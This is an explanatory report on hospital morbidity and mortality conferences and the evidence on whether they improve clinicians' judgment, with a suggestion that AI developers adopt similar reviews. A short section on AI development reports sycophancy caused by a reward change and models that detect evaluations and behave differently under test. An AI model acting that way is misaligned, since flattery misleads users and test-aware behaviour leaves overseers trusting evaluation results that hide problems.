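# Case-based failure review as a way to build safety judgment in AI developers

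## What case-based failure review is

Case-based failure review is a regular meeting in which practitioners discuss a real failure or near miss from their own field so that they make better decisions next time. The best-known form is the hospital morbidity and mortality conference, in which doctors have for about a century reviewed complications (morbidity) and deaths (mortality) among their own patients. AI companies could hold similar meetings about their own failures. Whether they should depends on how well the practice works in medicine and how much of it would carry over to AI development. The evidence that it works in medicine is weaker than the conference's reputation suggests.

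An invented case shows how such a meeting differs from ordinary teaching. A surgeon removes part of a 58-year-old man's bowel through keyhole incisions. At ten that evening the man's belly hurts and his pulse is 115, but his blood pressure is normal. His haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein that usually falls after bleeding, has not changed since the morning, and the drain in his abdomen holds almost nothing. The doctor on call, who is covering three wards, attributes the fast pulse to pain and prescribes morphine. At one o'clock the pulse is 120. A nurse telephones, and the doctor orders more morphine without coming to see the patient. At four the man collapses. The surgeon reopens the abdomen and finds two litres of blood and a clot blocking the drain. The patient survives after nine days in intensive care.

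In didactic instruction, an instructor presents principles or facts and the audience mostly listens. A lecturer might start from the principle that a fast pulse after abdominal surgery may mean hidden bleeding, even when the other readings look fine. Safer Care Victoria's *Concealed blood loss as a cause of postoperative deterioration*, a notice to clinicians from an Australian state agency, gives the reasons. Haemoglobin can be slow to fall in a patient who has not received much fluid, blood pressure can remain stable in younger and previously healthy people, and a clot or a kink can block a drain. The audience would write this down, and most of them could answer an exam question on it.

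At a conference, a colleague would tell the story in order, stop at ten o'clock, before anyone hears about the clot, and ask the others what they would do. Many would prescribe the morphine too, which is a defensible choice given what was known then. The colleague then continues to one o'clock, when the drug has had three hours to work and the pulse has gone up. Somebody points out that the failed treatment was new information. The nurse explains that she was uneasy, but she had rung once and got an order, and she did not know whom she could ring over the doctor's head. The group might agree that when pain relief does not bring down a fast pulse, someone goes to the bedside, and that if the on-call doctor cannot go, the nurse rings the surgeon. Safer Care Victoria similarly recommends a timely review when a patient does not respond to treatment as expected.

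Real cases are similar. In *Despite Clues, Failed to Rescue*, Ghaferi (2017) describes a 72-year-old woman whose team attributed her severe abdominal pain to a minor gynaecological operation. Her heart rate reached 145. Cardiologists started a blood thinner, and her doctors continued it after she vomited blood. Staff ordered urgent blood tests at two in the morning but didn't read them until six, and she died on the way to intensive care. Ghaferi, a surgeon, also cites a 2009 comparison in which the hospitals with the lowest and highest surgical mortality had almost identical rates of major complications. Among patients who had a complication, however, 12.5% died in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% in the high-mortality ones. Survival therefore depends heavily on what staff notice and do after something has started to go wrong, although staffing and equipment contribute to that gap as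 well as judgment.

The bleeding patient suffered an adverse event, which is harm caused by care rather than by the illness. A near miss is an error or hazard that could have caused harm but did not. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), on the US government's patient-safety website PSNet, gives the example of a nurse who hands pills to the wrong man in a shared room. The man notices that the pills are not his, but if he had been confused, he might have swallowed them. The nurse's actions would have been the same either way, so a near miss can be as good a case for discussion as a death.

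### Investigations, hearings and classroom dilemmas

Hospitals also investigate their failures, and people often confuse these investigations with case reviews. In a root cause analysis, a team collects records, interviews those involved, reconstructs the sequence of events and looks for weaknesses in the system that made the error likely. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019) describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The investigators found 17 separate errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name, and the hospital changed its systems. Such an investigation is meant to make the system safer and can succeed even if few people read the findings, whereas a case review is meant to help those who attend handle the next case better, even if the system stays the same.

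This distinction also separates two similar practices from other fields. A blameless postmortem is mainly an investigation, in which a software company analyzes an outage or fault in writing to find causes in the system, without punishing the people involved. An after-action review, or debrief, is a team's structured discussion of its own recent performance. It is mainly for learning, but the learners did the work themselves, whereas most of the audience at a conference was not involved in the case.

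In practice the conference is used both to teach clinicians and to fix the system they work in. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Guideline reference document for conducting effective Morbidity and Mortality meetings* (2017) gives its primary purpose as learning "by modifying judgment and clinical decision making", but reports a dispute over whether it should concentrate on clinicians' performance or also look for faults in the system. Safety specialists have a serious reason to prefer fixing the system. PSNet counts education among the "weak solutions" on which root cause analyses rely too heavily, and warning staff about blocked drains does not change the drains. A hospital should buy drains that do not clog if it can, but someone will still have to decide at night whether a fast pulse means pain. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) suggests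 a way to combine the two aims, which is to discuss what would help people to be careful instead of concluding that they should "be more careful next time".

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review for hospitals that use AI tools. The review takes its name from the morbidity and mortality conference but leans toward investigation, and each one should end with a corrective action, an accountable owner and a timeline. To try out the scheme, two clinicians, whose initials match those of two coauthors, sorted five illustrative cases along four dimensions and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their agreement on labels is not evidence that attending such a review helps a doctor make better decisions.

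The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Morbidity and Mortality Meetings* (2015) separates case review from disciplinary decisions about individuals. The consultant who treated the patient should stay unnamed or keep silent until the discussion has ended, and the chair passes any concern about an individual's practice to senior management. *Patient Safety 104*, a course summary from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), similarly treats root cause analysis as inappropriate for negligence or wilful harm. The separation protects candour, because people who expect punishment have good reason to leave out embarrassing details, which are often the useful ones. Researchers use the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise doubts without being punished. De Vos and colleagues argue that a conference both needs this belief and shapes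 it, and that some shame and guilt will remain in even the kindest meeting.

The third related practice is the classroom exercise with an invented dilemma. An ethics teacher might ask whether a doctor should break a confidence to protect a third party. The students get all the relevant facts, they know that they face a moral choice, and the difficulty is deciding which of two values matters more. In the on-call doctor's case, no values conflicted, because everyone involved wanted the patient to live. The decisive fact was missing, and nothing indicated that one o'clock was the time to decide. A real case keeps these features, and the people discussing it may face the same situation next week.

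Knowing how a real case ended can distort a reviewer's judgment of it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, and outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. Both make the decision about the morphine look worse than it was. Stopping the story at ten o'clock, before the outcome, is one way to reduce them.

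### Safety judgment

A case review tries to build safety judgment, which means noticing a hazard, weighing incomplete evidence about it, and acting or speaking up in time. A close equivalent in nursing research is Tanner's model of clinical judgment, which has four stages of noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024) applied the model to patients who are getting worse in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*.

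Knowing a rule does not get a person through those stages. Safer Care Victoria points out that students learn early to think of blood loss when a surgical patient's pulse rises, yet the state's reviewers traced several deaths to late recognition of bleeding. People can also rely on a rule instead of their own judgment. Nadaf and colleagues interviewed 16 nurses at a London hospital about the National Early Warning Score, which turns abnormal vital signs into points and sets thresholds for calling help. They concluded that junior nurses relied on it too heavily. The invented patient, with a pulse of 120 and every other sign normal, would score only 2 points, while the usual threshold for an urgent review is 5. Interviews in one hospital cannot establish how common such reliance is, but they show that a nurse can follow the score correctly and still fail to notice that a patient is deteriorating.

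Wanting to do the right thing is also not enough. In the case of the mistaken heart procedure, a junior neurosurgeon suspected the error but did not challenge the cardiologists because the procedure had reached a delicate point. Such silence is common. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* reports a staff survey in which 81% of respondents had had a specific safety concern in the previous four weeks. Over the same period, 83% had voiced a concern at least once and 41% had at least once decided not to, so at least roughly a quarter had done both. These are self-reports, but they suggest that speaking up depends heavily on the situation and not only on how conscientious a person is.

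### How researchers judge whether training works

Evaluators commonly sort the effects of training into the four Kirkpatrick levels. The definitions below follow Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2024).

- Level 1, reaction: how favourable, engaging and relevant participants find the training. In *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a survey of 698 participants in 54 French conferences, 91% were satisfied with how their conference ran.
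- Level 2, learning: whether participants gain the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. Doctors might score higher on a test about hidden bleeding after the session than before it.
- Level 3, behaviour: whether they apply it back at work. Ward records might show doctors reaching the bedside sooner when a fast pulse persists.
- Level 4, results: whether the outcomes that the training was for occur. Fewer surgical patients might die of bleeding.

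Evidence gets scarcer toward the bottom of this list. Gallant, Oddone Paolucci and colleagues examined 34 studies of university programmes, nearly all in health, in *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education* (2026). Of these, 88% measured reaction, 85% learning, 65% behaviour and 41% results. The last two figures overstate the evidence, since 9 of the 22 studies of behaviour and half of the 14 studies of results used self-report surveys. A doctor who ticks "I now examine patients sooner" is giving an opinion about their behaviour. Research on morbidity and mortality conferences has the same weakness. De Vos and colleagues found that most studies relied on quantitative methods, mainly surveys, and saw no definitive evidence that the meetings achieve their aims. Imperial College London's *Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, a page on its own research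 programme, describes the evidence as "mostly subjective perceptions of its value".

Even an evaluation that measures the right thing needs a control group, because wards change for many reasons. A control group is a set of people who do not get the training, or who get a different kind, and it shows what would have happened anyway. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons cites a level 4 result, a 40% fall in mortality over the three years after mandatory case review was introduced together with a "report card" for each surgeon. But a before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of case review from that of the report cards, or of anything else that changed in those years.

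Effect size, written d, puts differences on a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

d = (average of trained group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Suppose that trained doctors reach the bedside in 40 minutes on average and untrained doctors in 50, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The effect size is 0.5 in favour of training, written as -0.5 because fewer minutes are better. If the times follow a bell curve, the average trained doctor is faster than about 69% of the untrained ones.

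A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as wards or teams, to conditions by chance. The design suits a meeting that a whole ward attends, and it stops trained doctors from passing the lesson to nearby colleagues in the control group. However, colleagues on a ward resemble one another, so 200 doctors on ten wards provide less information than 200 doctors picked separately, and a trial with few groups can easily miss a real effect.

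### What AI developers decide

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Training adjusts those numbers to bring the model's outputs closer to what its developers want. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model produces outputs, a scoring process grades them, and the adjustments make high-scoring outputs more likely. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, often with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them.

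Developers use much of their judgment in deciding what the scoring rewards. OpenAI once added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. The company acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that its changes had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in check. Developers also use judgment in choosing which tests to run. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists automated evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat, along with informal "vibe checks" in which the company's experts spend time with a new model.

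Then somebody has to read the results, including the odd ones. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment, reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Like the dry drain, a clean test result may therefore mean either that there was nothing to find or that something kept the test from finding it. A company bases its launch decision, whether to release a model or update, on this kind of evidence. It can set some rules in advance, such as a score above which no model ships, but it cannot write one for every case in which the scores look fine and an experienced tester is uneasy.

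### The questions to settle

Finding out whether case-based failure review changes what people do requires level 3 or level 4 evidence, with something to compare it against. Satisfied participants and better test scores are encouraging, but they don't show whether behavior has changed.

The conference takes a lot of senior staff time. The Royal College of Surgeons of England recommends one to three hours of protected time for each meeting, usually monthly, with all of the unit's senior surgeons present. If didactic instruction, such as a lecture or an ethics course, changed behaviour as much in less time, a hospital or a company would do better to use that instead.

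Case-based failure review may not carry over fully from surgery to AI labs. Mui and colleagues, writing about AI tools in hospitals, list obstacles that surgeons do not face: developers update the systems, a failure may depend on hidden instructions or settings, and nobody may be able to reproduce it afterwards. Surgeons also see the same complication many times in a career, while an AI developer may be working on a different model within months. Lessons about a particular fault could therefore become outdated quickly, though lessons about how people interpret weak evidence might last longer.

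It is hard to tell whether case-based failure review improves safety judgment, because a lab has few teams to randomise and serious failures are too rare for a count of them to show much within a year or two. A usable measure would have to track something that happens earlier and more often, such as how soon staff raise a concern after the first odd result, and whether launch decisions change when they do.

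## The hospital morbidity and mortality conference

The American surgeon Ernest Codman tracked complications and deaths at his hospital in the early 1900s and called the method the End Result System. Xiong, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, credit Codman with being the first to record and review adverse events systematically. Surgical departments turned such reviews into a regular meeting, at first mainly to train young surgeons, and other specialties later adopted it.

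The meeting is now compulsory in much of medicine. The body that accredits US residency programmes, in which newly qualified doctors train for a specialty, has required it since 1983. Surgical programmes must hold it weekly, while most medical specialties can choose how often. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) notes that the accreditors give no guidance on what a meeting should contain. In France the practice dates from the 1990s. According to *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, the French health authorities decided in 2010 to make it mandatory in high-risk specialties such as surgery, anaesthesia, intensive care and oncology, and hospitals need it for accreditation. The UK's Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons also includes the meeting in its practice standards, according to *Morbidity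 and Mortality Conferences*, a review for veterinarians.

Regulators imposed these requirements before anyone had good evidence that the conferences make patients safer. The requirements also make such evidence harder to get, because few hospitals without a conference remain for comparison.

### One conference, step by step

Departments run the conference in very different ways. Dermody and colleagues describe one example, the monthly conference of the ear, nose and throat surgeons at the University of Michigan, who discuss three cases in an hour. In *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) studied 59 conferences at three French university hospitals. They read a year of documents from the conferences, sat in on one meeting of each, and followed the agreed improvements for a year.

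At Michigan, surgeons and residents submit cases. The criteria cover every surgical complication, every death within 90 days of an operation, unplanned readmissions and repeat operations within 30 days, and near misses. The department's quality leaders then choose a case because care departed from accepted practice or the practice was unclear enough to need discussion, or because the complication is a familiar one that colleagues should know how to prevent and manage. Many conferences rely on voluntary reports instead, and Xiong and colleagues cite several comparisons in which conferences missed complications that a surgical quality database had captured. Near misses rarely appear. Of the 766 cases in the French study, 9 were near misses and the rest were deaths or complications.

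The resident or fellow most closely involved presents the Michigan case in ten minutes, using a fixed set of eight slides. The first slide after the title states the event in one sentence, for example a nerve injury or an operation at the wrong site, and the presenter then goes through the patient's history. The format keeps the talk short, but the audience learns the outcome before the decisions, which makes hindsight bias more likely. No slide prompts the presenter to pause and ask colleagues what they would do next.

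Choosing who presents the case is also awkward. De Vos and colleagues observe that the people who treated the patient have the most accurate information but may feel shame and guilt. Residents learn from presenting, but they do so in front of the senior doctors they depend on.

Next, the Michigan presenter lists contributing factors (including biases in thinking), proposes a cause and summarises any relevant research. The French conferences were weak at this step. Participants looked for failures in care at 54 of the 59 conferences, searched thoroughly for their causes at 25, and used a structured method at 3. One reason is the time needed to investigate a case, which François and colleagues cite as an estimated 35 hours. Some hospitals therefore assign the work to a resident before the meeting. Hospitals can also divide the analysis among the audience. *Models of teaching medical errors*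 describes a monthly workshop on a single death. First-year residents decide whether an error caused the death, second-years look for root causes and draft a plan, and third-years judge whether the care met the accepted standard and rate the plan.

At Michigan, a moderator then leads five minutes of discussion. That is short for the part of the meeting when most attendees can exercise judgment instead of listening. De Vos and colleagues advise moderators to invite comments from people who find it hard to speak up, and to steer the group toward how the work was done rather than whether the harm was preventable in hindsight. The French meetings lasted longer, with a median of 87 minutes for roughly four or five cases.

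The group also proposes actions. Just after one Michigan patient's surgery, a doctor ordered drugs to prevent blood clots. The hospital's software dropped the order when the patient moved to the ward, so the patient went without the drugs. Residents had known about this fault for years and had worked around it. After the conference discussed the case, the hospital corrected the software for all patients within two weeks.

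Most improvements get less prompt attention. The French conferences agreed on 282 improvements in the study year, most commonly a new or revised checklist, protocol or policy. Of these, 53% had a named person in charge and 34% had a deadline. Departments carried out 76% at least in part. They checked the effect of only 26%, about half of them informally. Only 8 of the 59 conferences reviewed earlier decisions at later meetings.

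In the 38 studies that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, surgical departments typically held the conference weekly and covered many cases, while medical departments typically held it monthly, covered fewer cases, and spent more of the time on faults in the system. De Vos and colleagues' surgical department in Leiden has moved further from the traditional form. Its teams of surgeons, residents and ward nurses meet every week to discuss all the patients who went home the previous week, including those who did well, and all those due to come in the following week. Because a case no longer needs a bad outcome to be discussed, this format should reduce outcome bias, although each case presumably gets less time.

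### Education and quality improvement

Many safety specialists want the conference to concentrate on repairs because a repair can protect patients even when their doctors have never heard of the fault, as the Michigan software correction did. Others worry that a meeting devoted to repairs no longer trains anybody. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found education among the aims in 12 of 16 studies and quality improvement in 12. Several of the studies described the two aims as conflicting.

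Part of the conflict is about which cases to choose. A rare complication can teach surgeons a great deal even when it leaves the hospital with nothing to change. Test results that always arrive late may harm more people but make a dull lesson. The conflict is also about who runs the meeting. Anderson and colleagues surveyed 129 surgical departments in the United States and Canada and suspected that an emphasis on education leads departments to neglect record-keeping and reporting. Aaronson and colleagues surveyed 151 US training programmes in emergency medicine and found that education departments still often ran the conference, with too little connection to the hospital's quality system.

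Other researchers think the aims are compatible. Steel and colleagues cite Deshpande and colleagues, who found that standard procedures could support quality improvement without compromising education. Xiong and colleagues summarise a study by Szostek and colleagues in which ratings of the conference's educational value rose from 61% to 95% after the department added an audit of the system behind each case.

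Those ratings are opinions, and teachers and trainees do not always agree about what is educational. In the French survey of 698 participants, 42% of senior doctors fully agreed that the conference helped with initial medical education, compared with 30% of the residents receiving it. Residents were also less convinced that the conference improved patient safety (53% against 68%). The paper suggests that residents, who change units every six months, rarely stay long enough to see an improvement take effect. Kuper and colleagues, who interviewed participants and recorded conferences, noticed a similar gap between the teaching that staff valued and the learning that students valued.

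The two aims seem to compete mostly for cases and meeting time, and a department can pursue both by selecting some cases for each, as Michigan does. Researchers have rarely measured clinicians' judgment, so it is unknown whether a stronger focus on repairs makes it better or worse.

### Blame

Critics also say that conferences look for someone to blame, and they have some evidence. Participants discussed clinical practice at 54 of the 59 French conferences and communication or organisation at 29. De Vos and colleagues cite the paediatric surgeons Cromeens and colleagues, who attributed nearly all failures to individuals before introducing a more structured analysis, and still attributed 79% to individuals afterwards. In the French survey, 86% of respondents agreed at least partly that their meeting avoided blame, but only 36% agreed fully. Among those who added comments, four described an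 open and friendly atmosphere, and eight described blame, conflict and subjects that nobody could debate.

The survey gives little support to the reply that blame comes from shallow analysis. On this view, which the survey paper shares, people first notice what a colleague did, and only with more work do they find the staffing or software that made the mistake likely. Where participants discussed failures without analysing the causes, 34% fully agreed that the meeting avoided blame. Where they did not discuss failures at all, the figure was 49%, though it came from only 57 people. If the view were right, thorough analysis should close this gap, but the figure for conferences that practised it was 37%.

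Anonymity has not solved the problem either. Jansson and colleagues, whose study Steel and colleagues include, found that making cases anonymous did not change whether participants thought the discussion focused on individuals or on the system, though participants liked the anonymity.

Other defenders think that some personal responsibility belongs in the meeting. The sociologist Charles Bosk, whom De Vos and colleagues quote, described surgeons there as "putting on the hair shirt of professional responsibility". The Michigan department's written principles come close to the opposite view, that the process failed and not the individual. Neither position is ideal for training judgment. A doctor who has prescribed more morphine over the telephone needs to examine that decision, which will be easier if colleagues admit that they might have made the same one.

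### Research on conference formats

Most researchers have compared different ways of running the conference or asked attendees for their opinions of it. Across 19 controlled studies of changes to the conference, hospitals carried out more improvements when it had clearer objectives, standard elements and a formal link to a quality committee. Effects on education were inconsistent, but the methods were poorly suited to educational research, so participants may still have learned from the conferences.

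Steel and colleagues searched for studies published between October 2012 and February 2021, screened 824 records, and kept 16 studies, 13 of which used surveys. They judged the evidence insufficient to guide best practice. They excluded studies of clinical outcomes because they were asking how the meetings work, so their review provides no evidence on whether conferences prevent deaths.

François and colleagues looked for features of conferences that go with improvements departments carry out. They gave each agreed improvement up to six points: one for naming a person in charge, one for a deadline, up to two for completion and up to two for evaluation. Each conference's score was the total of these points, and the median was 10. Among conferences that scored 10 or more, 81% used a standard presentation with slides, compared with 29% of the others, and 94% kept a record of their decisions,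 compared with 57%. Both features still predicted a high score after adjustment for other characteristics. The number of cases and the attendance of doctors made no detectable difference.

Part of this result may be circular. The researchers found the improvements partly by reading each conference's documents, so a department that wrote its decisions down had more improvements for them to count. Well-organised departments might also prepare better slides and finish more of the improvements they start. François and colleagues acknowledge that a completed improvement does not necessarily help patients.

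The 2025 Michigan study compared attendees' ratings of presentations at three monthly conferences before the eight-slide template was introduced and three after. The average overall rating rose from 4.50 to 4.72 out of 5, an effect size of 0.33. The largest effect, 0.64, was on how clearly presenters explained their choice of case, which the template instructed them to do. The smallest, 0.27, was on corrective actions. The researchers received 127 responses before the change and 61 after it, so the more enthusiastic attendees may have been overrepresented in the second set. The ratings measure reaction, the first Kirkpatrick level. The corrected software is better evidence that a conference can change a hospital, but it is a single example that the department chose to report, and the study cannot show that the template contributed to the correction.

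### Deaths, cardiac arrests and infections

A few researchers have measured harm to patients. Kirschenbaum and colleagues (2010) combined a conference in an intensive care unit with an audit of patients' care. According to Xiong and colleagues, cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. Xiong and colleagues describe the study as controlled, but in their own table they class it as a before-and-after comparison. François and colleagues cite another single-hospital study from 2010, in which Nolan and colleagues linked peer review of cases to a significant fall in ventilator-associated pneumonia, a lung infection in patients on breathing machines. Xiong and colleagues also cite a study by Antonacci and colleagues, which is probably the source of the 40% fall in mortality that the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons quotes. That fall coincided with report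 cards for surgeons.

Other studies, including one in a neurosurgery department and one in an endoscopy unit, found no improvement. François and colleagues suggest that adverse events may have been too rare in the endoscopy unit to show an improvement. The 0.76% complication rate at one gastroenterology department in Xiong and colleagues' review supports this explanation. At that rate, a study would need about 6,000 procedures before the change and another 6,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of complications.

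The largest of these studies comes from Egypt. Elmenshawy, Fayed and colleagues at Alexandria University followed 4,589 patients in two 15-bed intensive care units and reported the results in a short abstract in the conference collection *ESICM LIVES 2016* (Bos, Schouten and colleagues, 2016). The study had four phases. After 16 months of ordinary care, the hospital introduced the conferences over three months, continued them for another 15, and then entered a 14-month "washout" period to see whether any benefit would last. Staff held 18 conferences, discussed 36 deaths and made 96 recommendations. The abstract calls the units ICU3 and ICU1, and gives these death rates:

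| Phase | ICU3 | ICU1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conferences (January 2012 to April 2013) | 44.2% | 21.0% |
| After their introduction (August 2013 to October 2014) | 25.1% | 20.5% |
| Washout (November 2014 to December 2015) | 28.3% | 25.2% |

The fall in ICU3 is very large, and some details fit the idea that the conferences caused it. ICU3 accounted for 28 of the 36 deaths that staff discussed, and it carried out 80% of its recommendations, compared with 60% in ICU1. Unexpected cardiac arrests and ventilator-associated pneumonia in ICU3 also fell by about three-quarters between two audits in 2013.

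The death rate in ICU1 is a reason to doubt that the conferences reduced deaths. It hardly changed overall, but within the 15 months after the conferences began it dropped to 17.3% and then climbed to 24.4%. A rate that moves by seven percentage points while the conferences continue must depend heavily on other things, such as how ill the patients are. The two audits also covered only one month each, and most of the other adverse events they measured did not change significantly. The researchers did not control for other differences between the periods that could affect deaths. They concluded only that the conferences had reduced some adverse events and "probably" mortality.

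Before-and-after studies of conferences are especially likely to mislead because departments often start conferences after an unusually bad period. Results then tend to return to a more ordinary level whatever the department does. This effect, called regression to the mean, could considerably lower a death rate as high as 44%.

Units that are worried about their results also tend to change several things at once. In the same collection of abstracts, Swinnen and colleagues describe a Belgian intensive care unit that set out to reduce ventilator-associated pneumonia after a sudden rise in 2007. Its first measures failed. In 2009 the staff stopped using one method of clearing patients' airways and adopted three new technologies, and the rate halved. If the unit had also started a conference that year, researchers comparing results before and after could have credited the conference with the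 whole improvement. Hospitals are also probably more willing to publish improvements than disappointments, which would make conferences look more effective in the published record than they are.

Some researchers count incident reports, but a rise in the count is hard to interpret. A conference that makes staff more candid should increase reporting, so a rise could mean either that care has become worse or that staff have become more open about mistakes.

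### Simulation and the Lyon trial

Staff who miss a conference learn little from it, even if the discussion is good. In a typical French department, only 8% of nurses attended at least one conference in the year, compared with 80% of senior doctors. Some hospitals have therefore started to turn cases into simulations, in which staff act out a similar emergency on their own ward. Staff in a simulation also face the uncertainty that is missing from a presentation when the outcome is already known.

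Silvagni, Spada and colleagues published a pilot of this approach in *Sim-SEA* in November 2026. They worked in a children's emergency department in Verona and used significant event audit, a structured team review that can cover successes and near misses as well as harm. In each of ten cycles during 2024, a project team analysed an event from the hospital's incident reports and wrote a scenario based on it. Teams of six then did two simulations of about 15 minutes, each followed by a 45-minute debrief. Of the 64 eligible staff, 59 took part, each in one cycle.

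The participants rated themselves higher afterwards on all six skills in the questionnaire, including decision-making and speaking up. Among the 35 who later dealt with a real emergency and completed the follow-up, the ratings were still above the starting level. The department also rearranged its workspace, introduced an aid for giving medicines and wrote a procedure for allocating roles. But the pilot had no control group, and people usually feel more capable at something they have just practised for two hours. Nobody checked whether the participants' performance had also improved.

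Researchers in Lyon planned a much stronger test. *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training* (Michel, Bui-Xuan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the protocol for a cluster-randomised trial on 15 wards in four hospitals, covering intensive care, orthopaedics, general surgery, emergency care and obstetrics. Every ward would hold at least three conferences a year for two years, and the trial would randomise what accompanied them.

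- Five wards would run the conference as usual.
- Five would also send the agenda and the agreed improvements to all staff, by e-mail or on paper, with monthly updates on progress.
- Five would choose from a wider range of cases and turn them into simulations on the ward. They would hold at least six sessions over the two years, involve about a quarter of the staff, and show the sessions live to colleagues on duty.

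The main outcome is the share of hospital stays whose records show at least one sign of an adverse event, such as a transfer to more intensive care or the use of a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. These signs come from routine data, so the count does not depend on how willing staff are to report errors. The researchers planned to compare how much the rate changed in each group from the year before the trial, which removes any trend that all the wards share. For example, if adverse events fell by three percentage points on the simulation wards and by two on the ordinary ones, they would attribute only one point to simulation.

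The trial's weakness is that it has too few wards. The researchers expected about 13,000 stays a year in each group, but patients on the same ward resemble one another. With the degree of similarity that the protocol assumes, 13,000 stays on five wards provide about as much information as 200 unrelated patients, although comparing each ward with its own past recovers some of the loss. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a reduction of 44% or more, for example from 10% of stays to 5.6%. The trial would probably miss the effect of a programme that prevented a fifth of adverse events, even though such a programme would be well worth having.

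Data collection began in July 2018 and was due to finish in spring 2021, so its last year fell during the Covid-19 pandemic. Searches by topic and registry number in December 2026 found no published results. A copy of the registry entry, Civil Hospices of Lyon's *Impact on the Adverse Event (AE) Incidence*, lists the trial's status as unknown and still gives an earlier plan for 18 departments.

If results appear, they could show whether circulating a conference's findings or rehearsing its cases is worthwhile, but not whether the conference itself works, because every ward in the trial holds one.

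## Case discussion compared with lectures and ethics courses

No published study appears to have compared the morbidity and mortality conference directly with ethics lectures and then measured what clinicians did. Searches in December 2026, including one of the biomedical archive PubMed Central, found none. Such a study would be hard to run because, as de Vos and colleagues point out, researchers cannot separate the conference's effect on patients from everything else that affects them. The available evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have compared interactive workshops with lectures, and case-based ethics courses with those that use other methods, but a conference is neither a workshop nor a course.

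Conferences and ethics courses are also usually meant to change different kinds of conduct. Conferences deal mostly with clinical errors, such as prescribing more morphine by telephone for a patient who is bleeding. Ethics courses deal with matters such as consent, confidentiality and honesty in research. A doctor could become more careful about consent and still miss the bleeding. They overlap most in teaching people to speak up. The nurse who did not know whom to ring over the doctor's head had both a clinical problem and an ethical one.

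A 2017 study by Khaje Mozaffari and colleagues came close to combining the two kinds of teaching. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics*, a trial of ethics counselling for midwives, summarises it. Students attended a 12-hour ethics workshop, and for three months ethics professors led sessions at morning report, a regular hospital meeting at which trainees present patients. After the training, the students respected patients' privacy and left out identifying details in more than 75% of the presentations. The study measured observed conduct rather than opinions, which is rare in this field. But it covered only how students talked about patients in a meeting. The students also received the workshop and the sessions together, so it is impossible to tell which helped.

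### How the Cochrane reviews changed

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research, published three versions of a review of educational meetings for health professionals, in 2001, 2009 and 2021. The included trials measured professional practice or patients' health, so they provide evidence at Kirkpatrick levels 3 and 4. The reviewers' view of lectures changed considerably between versions.

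The 2001 version is the source of the widespread belief that lectures do not work. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (O'Brien, Freemantle and colleagues, 2009), a reprint of that version, sorted 36 comparisons from 32 studies by format. Sessions counted as interactive if they included role-play, case discussion or skills practice. Interactive workshops had moderate or moderately large effects in 6 of 10 comparisons, and workshops combined with lectures had them in 12 of 19. A moderate effect meant, for example, that the trained group followed the recommended practice at least 11 percentage points more often. In the seven comparisons of lectures alone, only one measure in one study improved significantly. The reviewers concluded that lectures alone were unlikely to change practice.

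However, most of these trials compared a workshop or a lecture with no teaching, and they targeted different behaviours. One lecture trial concerned antibiotic prescribing in Sri Lanka, and another concerned cholesterol screening in the United States. Several workshop trials taught communication, such as how to talk to parents on the telephone. A doctor who rehearses a telephone call has practised almost exactly what the researchers will later measure. The workshops may therefore have done better because of their subjects or the rehearsal rather than the discussion.

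One lecture trial covered an ethical subject, the care of patients with "do not resuscitate" orders. In 1992, Sulmasy and colleagues found no significant change on any of their four measures, although one showed a relative difference of 40%. A difference that large can fail to reach significance in a small trial, so the result is weak evidence that the lecture had no effect. O'Brien and colleagues also included only meetings held away from the workplace, which would exclude most hospital conferences.

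By 2009 the number of trials had grown to 81. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, Bjørndal and colleagues, 2009) reported effects as adjusted risk differences. If a trained group goes from following a recommendation with 50% of patients to 60%, while an untrained group goes from 50% to 54%, the adjusted difference is 6 percentage points. The median effect of educational meetings was also 6 points. Meetings that mixed lecture and interaction had a median effect of 13.6 points, compared with 6.9 for lectures and 3.0 for interactive meetings. Lectures now ranked second instead of last, and the reviewers no longer dismissed them.

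Two other results from 2009 have opposite implications for case review. Meetings had no apparent effect on complex behaviours (−0.3 points). O'Brien and colleagues judged complexity by how many behaviours had to change and whether the organisation had to change too, and safety judgment would probably count as complex on both grounds. But meetings seemed to work better when the outcome at stake was serious, and most conferences discuss deaths and major complications.

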